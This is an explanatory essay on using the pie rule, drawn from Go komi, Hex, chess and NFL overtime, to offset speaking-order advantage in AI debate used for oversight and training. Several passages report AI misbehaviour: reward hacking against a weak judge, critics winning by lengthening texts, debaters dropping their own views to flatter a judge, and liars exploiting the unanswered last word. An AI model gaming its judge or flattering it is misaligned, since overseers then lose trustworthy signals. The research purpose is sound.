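# Can the pie rule cancel speaking-order advantage in AI debate?

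## What the pie rule does and how an AI debate runs

In the board game Go, the player with the black stones has the advantage of moving first. To compensate, the concise rules of the American Go Association, AGA (1991), give White 7½ extra points at the end of an even game, with the half point preventing a draw. In AI debate, two AI models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. One of the models has to speak first. If speaking order sways the verdict, could the debaters bargain over it, as Go players can over who takes Black and for how many points?

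The pie rule lets two people share a pie fairly when neither trusts the other to divide it. One cuts and the other chooses a piece. The cutter expects to get the smaller piece, and so does best by cutting as evenly as possible. Nobody else has to measure the pieces. The rule also works for a lopsided game, where one player sets the terms and the other picks which side to play. In Go, one player (the proposer) names the komi, the points White receives to compensate for moving second, and the other (the chooser) takes Black or White.

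### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Their simplest version has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
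5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge needs to be told what counts as winning, and the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Their running example is where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure after Bob's first answer and again after the passport problem, and been missing something both times.

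Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. Switching would concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, so she would lose the game. This rule is harsher than those of human conversation, but it keeps debates short because the judge sees only one path through the huge tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

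All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a debater who opens with a falsehood should expect to lose, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a weak image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. This is a large gain, but the setting favored the honest debater because neither side could lie about the pixels.

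Tests with language give less clear results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of one strong model debated little-known facts about science and technology. Human judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance (p = .068). The advantage of arguing for the correct answer, called the truth advantage, is what makes a debate worth holding. These results suggest that it exists with some judges and is perhaps small with others.

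### Why the verdict matters

Developers steer AI models partly by having people rate their output. This stops working once the output is too complicated for the rater to judge, a problem that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect as AI systems match or exceed human abilities across many tasks. Debate offers the rater an easier job. OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors could not do the experts' work, but they may be able to tell whose argument was stronger.

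Irving and colleagues make the point with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who sees a single proposed answer and can make only quick checks can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters are not perfect, and the researchers do not expect practical systems to reach that level.

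The verdict can then serve as a training reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on competition-style mathematics. The model wrote a solution, the same model wrote a critique, and a weaker model judged the exchange eight times. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if the solver won six of the eight, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, which closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The peak also lasted through many more training steps with a critic.

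If the debater in one position wins almost regardless of what it writes, the reward no longer separates good arguments from bad ones. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. This stopped when they capped the length of the critiques. A judge that favored whoever speaks last would distort the reward in a similar way.

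### Side, speaking order and role

Debaters can differ in which answer they defend, when they speak and what task they have to perform. Writers on debate often treat these three differences as one, but the vacation example is enough to show that they are separate.

A debater's side is the answer it argues for, so Alice's side is Alaska and Bob's is Bali. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters pick their own sides, and both can pick Alaska. Experimenters have mostly assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, because this lets them measure the honest win rate, the share of debates won by the debater with the correct answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call these debates "assigned-role", although the debaters are assigned answers. They also studied "open" debates, in which one debater argues for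 the answer it prefers and the other argues for the remaining answer.

Speaking order means who goes first in each round, which determines who has the last word. Alice went first, so if the debate stops after four statements, she never answers Bob's remark about expedited passports. If Bob instead opens with Bali and Alice replies with Alaska, both keep their sides, but Alice gets the final statement.

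School debating already treats side and speaking order as separate choices. Under the rules in KHSSL's *Public Forum Debate*, from a US high-school league's 2023–24 handbook, the team that wins a coin toss may choose either its side or its speaking position, and the other team makes the remaining choice. Neither team sets an adjustment to balance the two choices, so if one is more valuable, the winner of the toss keeps the advantage.

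The vacation debate is sequential, meaning the second speaker sees the first speaker's statement before answering in the same round. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round seeing only earlier rounds, so neither has the last word. Alice and Bob would name their destinations at the same time. In the next round, Alice would bring up the passport while Bob, who couldn't yet see her point, complained about the cold in Alaska. He could mention the expedited service only in the round after that.

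One debater's text still has to come first on the page, though. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, it was always Alice's. To deal with this, Carro and colleagues also produced a version of each simultaneous debate with the two debaters' arguments swapped. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) explains that swapping the arguments in a sequential debate would make it incoherent, because the second debater is replying to the first.

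There is a theoretical reason to expect order to matter in sequential debates. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a stripped-down game in which debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who updates perfectly on them. One debater wants to push the judge's estimate up and the other wants to push it down. Whoever goes second chooses each fact with the opponent's latest choice in view, and this can only help. In symbols, the inequality behind the result is

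max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> φ(x, y) ≤ min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> φ(x, y),

where φ is the judge's final estimate, x is the choice of the debater pushing it up and y the choice of the debater pushing it down. On the left the upward debater moves first, and the result is never higher than on the right, where that debater moves second. This is the reverse of Go, where the first player has the edge. Real judges do not update perfectly, and a strong opening might stick in their minds, so with them the effect could run either way.

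A debater's role is the task the protocol assigns it. Alice and Bob have the same role because each must name a destination, defend it and attack the other's. Their roles would differ if Alice had to recommend a destination and Bob only had to find something wrong with it, since Bob would no longer have to argue for Bali or any other place.

Irving and colleagues describe a debate of that kind about counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, with 15 below 50 and 11 in the upper half. The true total is 25. Bob never gives a count himself and only has to say which half contains the error. He picks the upper half. Alice must then split that half and give a count for each part, Bob picks a part, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that number.

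A debater's role often determines when it speaks, because a critic needs something to criticise. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' debates, for example, the solver always speaks before the critic. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model first writes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and then it and a critic give their speeches simultaneously. The critic may even agree with the solution, so its role does not determine its side either.

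### Putting the advantages on one scale

Speaking order and having the correct answer can both raise a debater's chance of winning. The judge relies on the advantage from having the correct answer, so any advantage from speaking order is a nuisance. It helps to measure both advantages on a scale where they can be added and subtracted. Percentages work badly for this because a debater who already wins 95% of the time cannot gain another ten points.

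Log-odds avoid the problem. The log-odds of winning are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance of winning, p, divided by the chance of losing. They are zero at even chances, positive for a favourite, negative for an underdog, and have no ceiling. Suppose Alaska is the better answer, and Alice would win 70% of debates if order made no difference. Alice's truth advantage is then 0.85 in log-odds. If speaking second adds 0.4 and speaking first subtracts 0.4, Alice wins 78% of debates when speaking second and 61% when speaking first.

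For a debater who starts at 95%, the same shifts give 97% and 93%. The order effect, the change from speaking first instead of second, is 17 percentage points for Alice and 4 for this debater, but in log-odds it is −0.8 for both. A log-odds handicap of 0.4 in favour of the first speaker would cancel it and bring Alice back to 70% whether she speaks first or second. These numbers are invented, and they assume that order shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every debate. Data from real judges could contradict that assumption.

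### The missing number

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their debate game treats the first and second player differently, which could produce a significant first-mover advantage or disadvantage. They thought such an effect would at least be measurable. Their suggested remedies included komi, simultaneous statements, and playing each question twice with the order reversed. They gave 6.5 points as the komi for Go, but did not give a figure for debate or explain how to find one.

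Go organisations set komi, the points White receives for moving second, by counting Black's wins and raising the figure over several decades. Debate has no such record, and the right compensation for speaking order might change with the judge, the debaters or the kind of question. Under the pie rule the organiser would not need to know the right figure, because one debater would set the compensation and the other would then choose whether to speak first or second.

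## How naming a price and choosing a side makes a game fair

Suppose two equally strong Go players sit down without a fixed komi. Write p(k) for Black's chance of winning when White receives k points. More komi helps White, so p(k) falls as k rises. The proposer names k. The chooser then takes Black if p(k) is above one half and White if it is below, and wins with whichever of p(k) and 1 − p(k) is larger. That leaves the proposer with the smaller one:

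proposer's chance = min(p(k), 1 − p(k)).

This can't exceed one half, and it equals one half only at the komi where p(k) = ½. A proposer who wants to win therefore looks for the komi at which the choice of colour makes no difference. Here are some invented numbers for a game that can't end in a draw:

| Komi | Black wins | White wins | Chooser takes | Proposer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 36% | Black | 36% |
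| 5 | 59% | 41% | Black | 41% |
| 6 | 53% | 47% | Black | 47% |
| 7 | 46% | 54% | White | 46% |
| 8 | 40% | 60% | White | 40% |

A proposer who names a komi of 4, hoping to play Black, ends up with White and a 36% chance of winning. The best proposal is 6, and the chooser then takes Black and wins 53% of the time. The fair komi is about 6.4, but if komi must be a whole number, nobody can name it, and the chooser keeps the remaining advantage. That advantage is limited because moving from 6 to 7 lowers Black's chance by seven percentage points, so one of the two must put Black within 3.5 percentage points of 50%.

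The chooser can also get an even chance of winning by tossing a coin for the colour, since ½p(k) + ½(1 − p(k)) is one half at any komi. Someone who knows nothing about Go openings can therefore expect to win half the time as chooser against an equal opponent. The proposer can gain an advantage only if the chooser relies on a mistaken judgement.

Suppose player A and player B are not equally strong. As komi rises, A's chance of winning with Black falls and A's chance with White rises. If A names the komi, B picks the colour that leaves A with the smaller chance, so A does best to name the komi where the two chances are equal. Say A wins 63% of the time with Black and 57% with White at komi 6, and 60% with either colour at komi 7. A names 7 and wins 60% of the time. B would also have named 7, because B's chance at that komi is 40% with either colour. *How to Divide the Possession of a Football?*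 (Che and Hendershott, 2007) proves the general version for overtime in American football, showing that if both teams know the odds, the rule removes the advantage of position and the better team remains the favourite.

### From game records to Go programs

Go organisers took decades to find the right komi. Professional Go in Japan had none before the 1920s, and early figures were as low as 2.5 or 3 points. They rose to 4.5 and then to 5.5, which a major tournament called the Oza adopted in 1955 and which became standard over the following decades. In 2002 the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, raised its komi to 6.5 because Black was still winning 51.855% of games. China went from 5.5 to 7.5. Black's openings became more ambitious once Black had to win by more, so the old records no longer reflected how people played.

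A strong program can play enough games against itself to estimate the whole curve. lightvector (2020), in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, published estimates from KataGo, lightvector's own Go program. These are Black's chances at five values of komi:

| Board and rules | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19×19, Japanese | 56% | 52% | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| 19×19, Chinese | 55% | 56% | 56% | 49% | 41% |
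| 9×9, Japanese | 70% | 48% | 26% | 17% | 13% |

In Go on the full board, Japanese rules give White 6.5 points for moving second, which is almost exactly right. Chinese rules give White 7.5, which looks too high, since White then wins 59% of the time.

At a komi of 5.5, KataGo wins 56% of games as Black, while the professionals won about 52%, probably because people make more mistakes, which outweigh a point or two of komi. The fair komi may also depend on who is playing. In skydyr's forum thread *Komi Bidding from "End of Game under AGA..."* (2014), the Go player Bill Spight guessed that it might be as low as 3.5 for weak amateurs. Another contributor, hyperpape, replied that nobody had offered much evidence for large differences of this kind.

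The Chinese row is flat between 5.5 and 6.5 because Chinese rules count both stones and territory on a 361-point board, so the margin before komi is nearly always odd. Raising the komi from 5.5 to 6.5 therefore changes almost no results, while raising it to 7.5 turns every game Black would have won by seven points before komi into a loss. If the players may only name half points, the best proposal is 6.5, and the chooser takes Black with a 56% chance of winning, a larger remaining advantage than in the invented table.

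Ootakamoku, another contributor to skydyr's thread, suggested removing it by setting komi at a whole number and settling ties with a weighted lottery. If Black wins every tie at komi 7, Black's chance of winning is 56%, the same as at komi 6.5. If White wins every tie, Black's chance is 41%, the same as at komi 7.5. If White wins 40% of the ties, Black's chance is 56 − 0.4 × 15 = 50%. The proposer would name the lottery's weight along with the komi.

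The effect of a point of komi depends heavily on board size. Under Japanese rules, one point shifts Black's log-odds of winning by about 0.28 on the 19×19 board, judging from the figures at 5.5 and 7.5. On the 9×9 board, going from 5.5 to 6.5 shifts them by about 1.9. A proposer who is off by half a point therefore loses very little on the 19×19 board but a great deal on the 9×9 board.

### Perfect play and swapping after the opening

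The 7×7 board is an extreme case. Under Japanese rules, KataGo wins 99% of games as Black at komi 7.5, 50% at 8 and 3% at 8.5. It plays close to perfectly on a board this small, and 8 is also the correct komi in its published opening books. Between perfect players, Black would always win below 8, draw at 8 and lose above it. A proposer who may name a whole number would therefore name 8 and draw, but if the rules require a half point, the chooser would win every game.

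In any game of finite length without chance, hidden information or draws, one side can force a win from every position. Whatever komi the proposer names, a perfect chooser works out which side can force the win and takes it. Under perfect play, p(k) is always 0 or 1, so no komi makes it one half. The pie rule can even out such a game only if the players are unsure who would win.

Hex is a game of this type. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so a draw is impossible. The mathematician John Nash showed that the player who moves first can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would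 win, which is impossible.

To make up for this, Hex players normally use a swap. One player makes the opening move, and the other either replies to it or takes it over. The opening move works like komi. The chooser will take over a stone in the centre because it is too strong and leave one in a far corner because it is too weak, so the proposer looks for something in between. In theory the chooser can always win. By 2013 computers had worked out the winner after every possible opening on boards up to 9×9, so a chooser with that list can look up the winning side and then only has to play it well enough to win. People usually play on 11×11 or larger boards, where they can't calculate that far, and there the swap works well.

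Renju, a form of five-in-a-row that strongly favours Black, needs a longer opening. Under the swap rule used at its world championships from 1989 to 1995, one player put a black stone in the centre, the other put a white stone beside it, and the first player added a second black stone nearby. The player who placed the white stone then chose a colour. White moved next, and Black then had to offer two places for the fifth stone and let White pick one, which gave White some further compensation. Players soon settled on openings in which the white stone went diagonally next to the centre. In 1996 the organisers changed the rule so that one player placed all three stones.

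A proposer who sets up a position has more ways to gain an advantage than one who names a number. In *The pie rule*, a discussion among Go players, shapenaji considered replacing komi with a swap after the first move. A player who likes fighting for the centre could open there against an opponent who dislikes such games. The opponent would have to either play the centre or play against it without komi, and might be bad at both. Another participant, hyperpape, doubted that styles differ enough for one move to give such an advantage.

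The a(k) and b(k) from the earlier calculation illustrate shapenaji's worry. When komi is the only thing to set, a(k) and b(k) cross at one point, which both players want. With a choice of opening positions, A's chances may be about the same from either side in several of them, say 50% in a quiet position and 55% in a wild one. If A proposes, A will pick the wild one, and B can't remove the disadvantage by switching sides.

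### Chess clocks and yard lines

In Go and Hex the two sides do nearly the same thing. The pie rule works just as well when they do different things, as long as something can be traded between them.

An Armageddon game is a chess tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black. White moves first but must win, so Black gets less time on the clock. McShane (2023), in his Spectator column *Bidding one's time*, gives five minutes for White and four for Black as typical. The right difference depends on the players. Strong players draw more often, which makes Black's side more valuable, and McShane points out that they therefore need a bigger time handicap.

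Some organisers let the players set Black's time by bidding. White's time is fixed, and each player writes down the least time they would accept to play Black. The lower bidder plays Black with that much time. McShane recounts that at the 2010 US championship, White had an hour and Gata Kamsky won the bidding with 25 minutes. He was in serious trouble during the game but held a draw against Yury Shulman, which was enough for the title. In the simpler pie rule version, one player names Black's time and the other picks a colour.

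American football has a stronger imbalance. In sudden-death overtime the first team to score wins, so it helps to get the ball first. Che and Hendershott report that 100 of the first 355 overtime games in the National Football League (NFL) ended with the winner of the coin toss scoring on its first possession. In 2002 the team that won the toss won 17 of 25 overtime games.

Distance can make up for this, because a team that starts close to its own goal line has a long way to go, and if it loses the ball there, the opponent will be close to scoring. Marginal Revolution's *Markets for football possessions* (2005) reproduces a proposal that its supporters sent to the NFL after the 2002–3 season. The loser of the coin toss would name the yard line where the attack starts, and the winner would decide whether to attack or defend from there. The supporters also suggested sealed bids, with the ball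 going to the team willing to start further back. Tom Donahoe, then president of the Buffalo Bills, called the auction "way too revolutionary for the National Football League".

The Baltimore and Philadelphia teams proposed the rule again in 2021 under the name "spot and choose". The winner of the coin toss would decide whether to name the spot or choose a side. The Baltimore Ravens' *Pundits Love Ravens' Reported 'Spot and Choose' Overtime Rule Change Proposal* gives an example in which one team names the 10-yard line and the other must either attack from its own 10 or defend.

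In an account the NFL (2021) published that April, the league's analysts estimated which starting spot would favour neither team. In the first half of ordinary games, the two teams were equally likely to score next when a drive started at the attacking team's own 13-yard line. A spot at the 10 would therefore favour the defence slightly. First-half drives are an imperfect guide, because a team that needs only a field goal to win will play differently from one that still has half an hour to go. The analysts also expected weather, the strength of the teams and the accuracy of the kickers to affect the choice. The league didn't adopt the proposal, and it was off the agenda a year later, according to the Baltimore Ravens' *Two Overtime Rule Change Proposals Made, But Not From Ravens*.

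### When the players disagree about the fair price

Suppose A thinks a fair komi is 6 points and B thinks it is 8. If A proposes 6, B takes Black and gives White 6 points for moving first, which B considers worth 8, so B gains 2 by B's estimate. If B proposes 8, A takes White and gains 2 by A's estimate. The proposer gains nothing in either case, so each player would rather choose than propose.

This reverses when the proposer knows the other player's figure. If B knows that A considers 6 fair, B proposes just over 6. A takes White, thinking it is slightly better, and B gets Black for almost 2 points less than B thinks it is worth. In *Komi pie*, a forum thread about using the pie rule in Go, a player called billywoods worked through a similar example and saw "lots of scope for mind games".

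These gains depend on A's and B's differing estimates of the fair komi, which can't both be right. A game with one winner has only one fair komi for each pair of players, even if A is better with White and B with Black, because the komi that gives A equal chances with both colours does the same for B. If that komi is 7, B gains one point by taking Black at 6, and A loses one. If it is 6, B gains nothing.

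Che and Hendershott analyse a rule of this kind for football overtime, in which one team proposes a yard line and the other picks a side. They prove that when each team has some private information about how the game will go, such as that its kicker is hurt, the chooser does better on average than the proposer. The proposed yard line reveals part of what the proposer knows, and the chooser can add that to its own information before picking a side. If a coin toss decides who proposes, its result will therefore affect who wins, which the rule was supposed to prevent, though the effect should be smaller than under the ordinary coin toss.

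Their alternative is an auction. Both teams bid a yard line, the lower bidder gets the ball, and the attack starts at an agreed point between the bids. In the example from *Auctioning the NFL overtime possession*, an earlier version of their argument, the bids are 18 and 21 yards, and the team that bid 18 gets the ball. Bidding is safer than proposing. Suppose a team that would have proposed the 20 bids 20 instead. If it wins, it starts at the 20 or further forward, and if it loses, the other team starts at the 20 or further back. Either way, it does at least as well as it would have on the same side of a proposal at the 20, and the opponent can no longer choose the side that is worse for it. When both teams have the same information, the auction and the pie rule lead to the same yard line.

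The two Go players can also hold an auction. They call out rising values of komi until one drops out, and the other plays Black at that value. If A drops out at 6, B plays Black at a komi of 6 and gains 2. Deng and Qi (2009), in *Priority Right Auction for Komi Setting*, object to this kind of auction because it favours the player with the higher figure. But A has a good reason to keep bidding past 6. Unlike the loser of an ordinary auction, who gets nothing, A will get White plus whatever komi the bidding has reached.

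In *Auction Theory for Sudden-Death Chess Games*, Miranda Zanetti works out how far A should go. The model is about clock times in Armageddon games, but it applies to any pair of sides with a payment between them. Each player knows only their own figure and the range the other's comes from, and wouldn't change their figure on learning the other's. If every komi from 5 to 9 is equally likely, each player in a rising auction should stay in until the komi is a third of the way from their own figure to the top of the range. A, whose figure is 6, drops out at 7. B then plays Black and gives White 7 points, and each player gains 1 point by their own figure.

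Proposers should also adjust their figures. In the same model, the best proposal lies halfway between the proposer's own figure and the middle of the range, which is 7. A should propose 6.5 and B should propose 7.5. The results, with each gain measured by that player's own figure, are as follows:

| Procedure | Komi | Black | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proposes own figure | 6 | B | 0 | 2 |
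| B proposes own figure | 8 | B | 2 | 0 |
| B proposes, knowing A's figure | just over 6 | B | almost 0 | almost 2 |
| A proposes, knowing only the range | 6.5 | B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B proposes, knowing only the range | 7.5 | B | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rising auction, best bidding | 7 | B | 1 | 1 |

The split in the last row is perfectly even because 6 and 8 are equally far from the middle. The auction's more general advantage is that it always gives Black to the player who values it more, which the pie rule sometimes fails to do. Suppose A proposes 6.5 and B's figure is 6.3 instead of 8. B takes White, and A gets Black at a komi half a point higher than A thinks fair, even though B valued Black more.

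Deng and Qi wanted a procedure that would leave both players equally satisfied and give neither a reason to lie. Call the players' stated figures b₁ and b₂. The player who takes Black at komi t gains b₁ − t, and the one who takes White gains t − b₂. These are equal only if

t = (b₁ + b₂)/2,

so the komi has to be the average of the two figures. Now let the higher bidder always play Black. With honest bids of 6 and 8 the komi is 7. But A can claim 7.8 instead of 6, B will still play Black, and A will receive 7.9 points. Deng and Qi prove that every procedure without chance runs into this sort of problem.

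Deng and Qi's solution, EQUAL CUT, sets komi at the average and then draws lots for the colours. A higher bid by A raises the komi, which A is equally likely to give or receive. On average the bid makes no difference, so A has no reason to lie. Deng and Qi also prove that this is the only procedure that meets all their conditions.

It has two weaknesses. The first is that half the time A will get Black and give B 7 points for it, though A considers it worth 6 and B considers it worth 8. Both are then equally dissatisfied and would like to swap. The second is that if the bid makes no difference on average, A has no positive reason to tell the truth. Deng and Qi answer that honest bids remove all risk, because they leave the players equally well off whichever way the lots fall. A cautious player will therefore be honest if the other one is. They prove that no procedure can reward honesty outright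 while keeping the other conditions.

In practice, the bidding may rarely change who wins. Players at the Maidenhead Go tournament in England bid for komi, and one regular, Uberdude, wrote in skydyr's thread that usually only a couple of games at each tournament are close enough for the bidding to matter.

### What the pie rule needs

The pie rule can even out a game if four conditions hold.

1. The price has to shift the odds smoothly. Half a point of komi on the 19×19 board does this, and half a point on the 7×7 board decides the game. Somebody also has to be able to collect the price and count it towards the result. Go has a score and chess has a clock, but a debate before a judge has neither, so its organisers would have to invent a price.

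2. Both players have to care only about winning, and be willing to take either side. Some Go players aren't. One contributor to *The pie rule*, wms, hated swaps because they took away the opening he or she wanted to try. Someone who insists on Black for reasons like this will accept a komi that is too high. Two players who have agreed beforehand who should win can name any komi they like.

3. Their estimates of the fair price have to be similar. Otherwise the chooser has an advantage, or the proposer does if he or she has guessed what the chooser thinks. Some of the result then depends on skill at bargaining. skydyr objected to komi bidding in tournaments for this reason, because ratings are supposed to measure skill at Go.

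4. The result has to be uncertain once the price is known. A chooser who can calculate the winner will simply take the winning side, unless the proposer can name a price that leads to a draw.

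## What speaking order does to the outcome of AI debates

Most experiments in which AI debaters compete for a verdict suggest that the second speaker has the advantage, so the first would need the compensation. One experiment with human judges found an advantage for the first speaker, like the first player's advantage in Go. Both results are hard to interpret because speaking order can help or hurt a debater for several unrelated reasons.

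### Four sources of advantage

Suppose Alice and Bob debate their vacation for three rounds, with Alice speaking first in each. Bob reads each of Alice's speeches before writing his own, so he can answer all three. Alice can answer only two of his, because the debate ends with his third. Bob's extra chance to rebut lets him write better speeches, because he can drop a claim that Alice has just disproved and attack whatever she has just said.

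Bob's third speech also goes unanswered. If he uses it to claim that Bali no longer requires a passport, the judge will never hear Alice's correction. This would help Bob even if he had written the speech before reading any of Alice's.

The other two sources are biases in the judge. A judge who hears Alice's account first may fit everything afterwards into it, and treat Bob's points as objections to an established view. This anchoring helps Alice. A judge may also favour whichever text appears first, or last, on the page, regardless of the argument. That bias can help either debater, and it can occur even in a simultaneous debate, where neither debater has an extra rebuttal.

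An experiment that only compares first speakers with second speakers measures the combined effect of all four. To separate them, researchers have to remove some, which the oldest experiment on AI debate happens to do.

### The pixel game of 2018

In Irving and colleagues' game with handwritten digits, each player revealed two pixels in the short version and three in the long one. The judge saw only the final set of pixels, not who had revealed each one or when, so anchoring and position on the page could not have affected its decision.

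The researchers also tried two rules for the liar. Under the stricter rule, the liar had to name a wrong digit before the first move, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one. Under the looser rule, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge's best guess was any of the nine wrong digits. The honest player won this often:

| Pixels | Liar commits in advance | Honest player first | Honest player second | Gain from going second (log-odds) |
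|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 0.23 |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 0.76 |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 0.31 |

Going second helped in all four versions of the game. In the short game, the gain fell from 17.4 percentage points to 2.9 when the liar had to commit to a digit. Part of that fall occurs because percentages can't exceed 100, but the gain in log-odds also fell by more than half. This is probably because an uncommitted liar who moves last can use the final pixel to push the judge towards whichever of the nine wrong digits is closest, while a committed liar can push towards only one. The value of speaking second therefore depends on how freely the rules let a debater change course, even with the same judge and pictures.

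Irving and colleagues also give an argument that the second player can never be worse off. Suppose the honest player has a plan that wins when moving first. The same plan works when moving second:

1. In each round the liar reveals a pixel.
2. The honest player then reveals the pixel that the plan called for before the liar moved.
3. If the liar has already taken that pixel, the honest player reveals any other one and pretends that the two players' pixels were the other way round.

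At the end, the judge sees the same set of pixels as if the honest player had gone first and followed the plan, so the honest player wins. The liar can borrow a winning plan in the same way.

Nash's proof that the first player wins at Hex uses the same kind of strategy-stealing argument but reaches the opposite result. In Hex, the first player gets an extra stone on the board, which never hurts. In the pixel game, both players reveal the same number of pixels, so order only changes who has seen more before choosing.

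This argument carries over to a debate in words only if the order of the speeches doesn't affect the judge. Bob can write the speech he would have written without reading Alice's, but the judge will then read it after Alice's speech instead of before it, and that may change its effect. The argument covers the extra chance to rebut, but it doesn't rule out that anchoring helps Alice more than reading her speeches helps Bob.

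### Second speakers in debates about moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested speaking order with language models. They collected 300 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept only the 145 questions that each model answered consistently.

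The four models, GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then debated each other in all six pairings. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Each pairing debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 sequential debates per pairing.

If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings, which requires a win rate of about 56%. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the second speaker's estimated win rate was above one half, but not significantly. This was also the most uneven pairing, with GPT-o3 winning 76% of the debates, so fewer debates were close enough for speaking order to change the result.

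The way the debaters got their stances makes this result harder to interpret. Before each debate, one model chose a stance, and the other had to defend the opposite one. The model that chose always spoke first. It also received a description of the judge's personality, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that favoured doing one's duty might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice.

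When the models received a description of the judge's personality, they often abandoned their own view and chose the stance that such a judge would like. They did this far more often than when they received no description (p < 0.0001), and the two GPT models did it more in debates than when they addressed the judge without an opponent. But the judge never received the personality and was instructed to be objective, so first speakers often chose their stance to suit a personality the judge didn't have.

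This could produce a second-speaker advantage with no help from speaking order. Carro and colleagues found that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. They also found that the judge tended to pick the same stance on a question whoever defended it, in 86% of the sequential debates on average. Suppose that figure had nothing to do with order, and that first speakers chose the stance the judge disliked in 59% of debates. Second speakers would then win

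0.59 × 0.86 + 0.41 × 0.14 = 56%

of the time, which is enough for a significant result.

Carro and colleagues argue that unequal assignments can't explain the imbalance, because each debater opens at least once and argues both stances. This controls for differences between the models, but not between the stances. If both models in a pairing choose the same stance, whoever argues that stance speaks first in both debates, so the effect of speaking first can't be separated from the weakness of the stance. If they choose opposite stances, each model keeps its stance while the order changes, which isolates the effect of order. The figure of 290 debates combines both cases. Counting only the second kind would show how much of the advantage comes from speaking order.

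The study also offers weak evidence that some debaters use the second position better than others. GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates than in sequential ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. GPT-4o was 53 points ahead of Gemini in simultaneous debates and 6 points behind in sequential ones, measured in Elo, the rating system used in chess. If that difference is more than noise, the fair compensation for speaking order depends on who is debating.

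### The last word and the extra rebuttal

Older experiments support the idea that AI judges favour the last speaker. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged 66 competitive debates, each with two teams in the opening half and two in the closing half. It never chose an opening team, and it chose the team that spoke last 56 times. The researchers suggest that the last team looks stronger because it can refute the others without being refuted. When they used their own system to have a model work through the same debates speech by speech, the four teams won 13, 21, 15 and 17 times. The speeches were identical, so much of the last team's success must have come from how GPT-4 read them.

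In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) separated the effect of speaking order from the effect of the order in which the prompt lists the two sides when asking a model who won. GPT-3.5 favoured the side listed second. With the listing held fixed, it also favoured the side that had spoken last.

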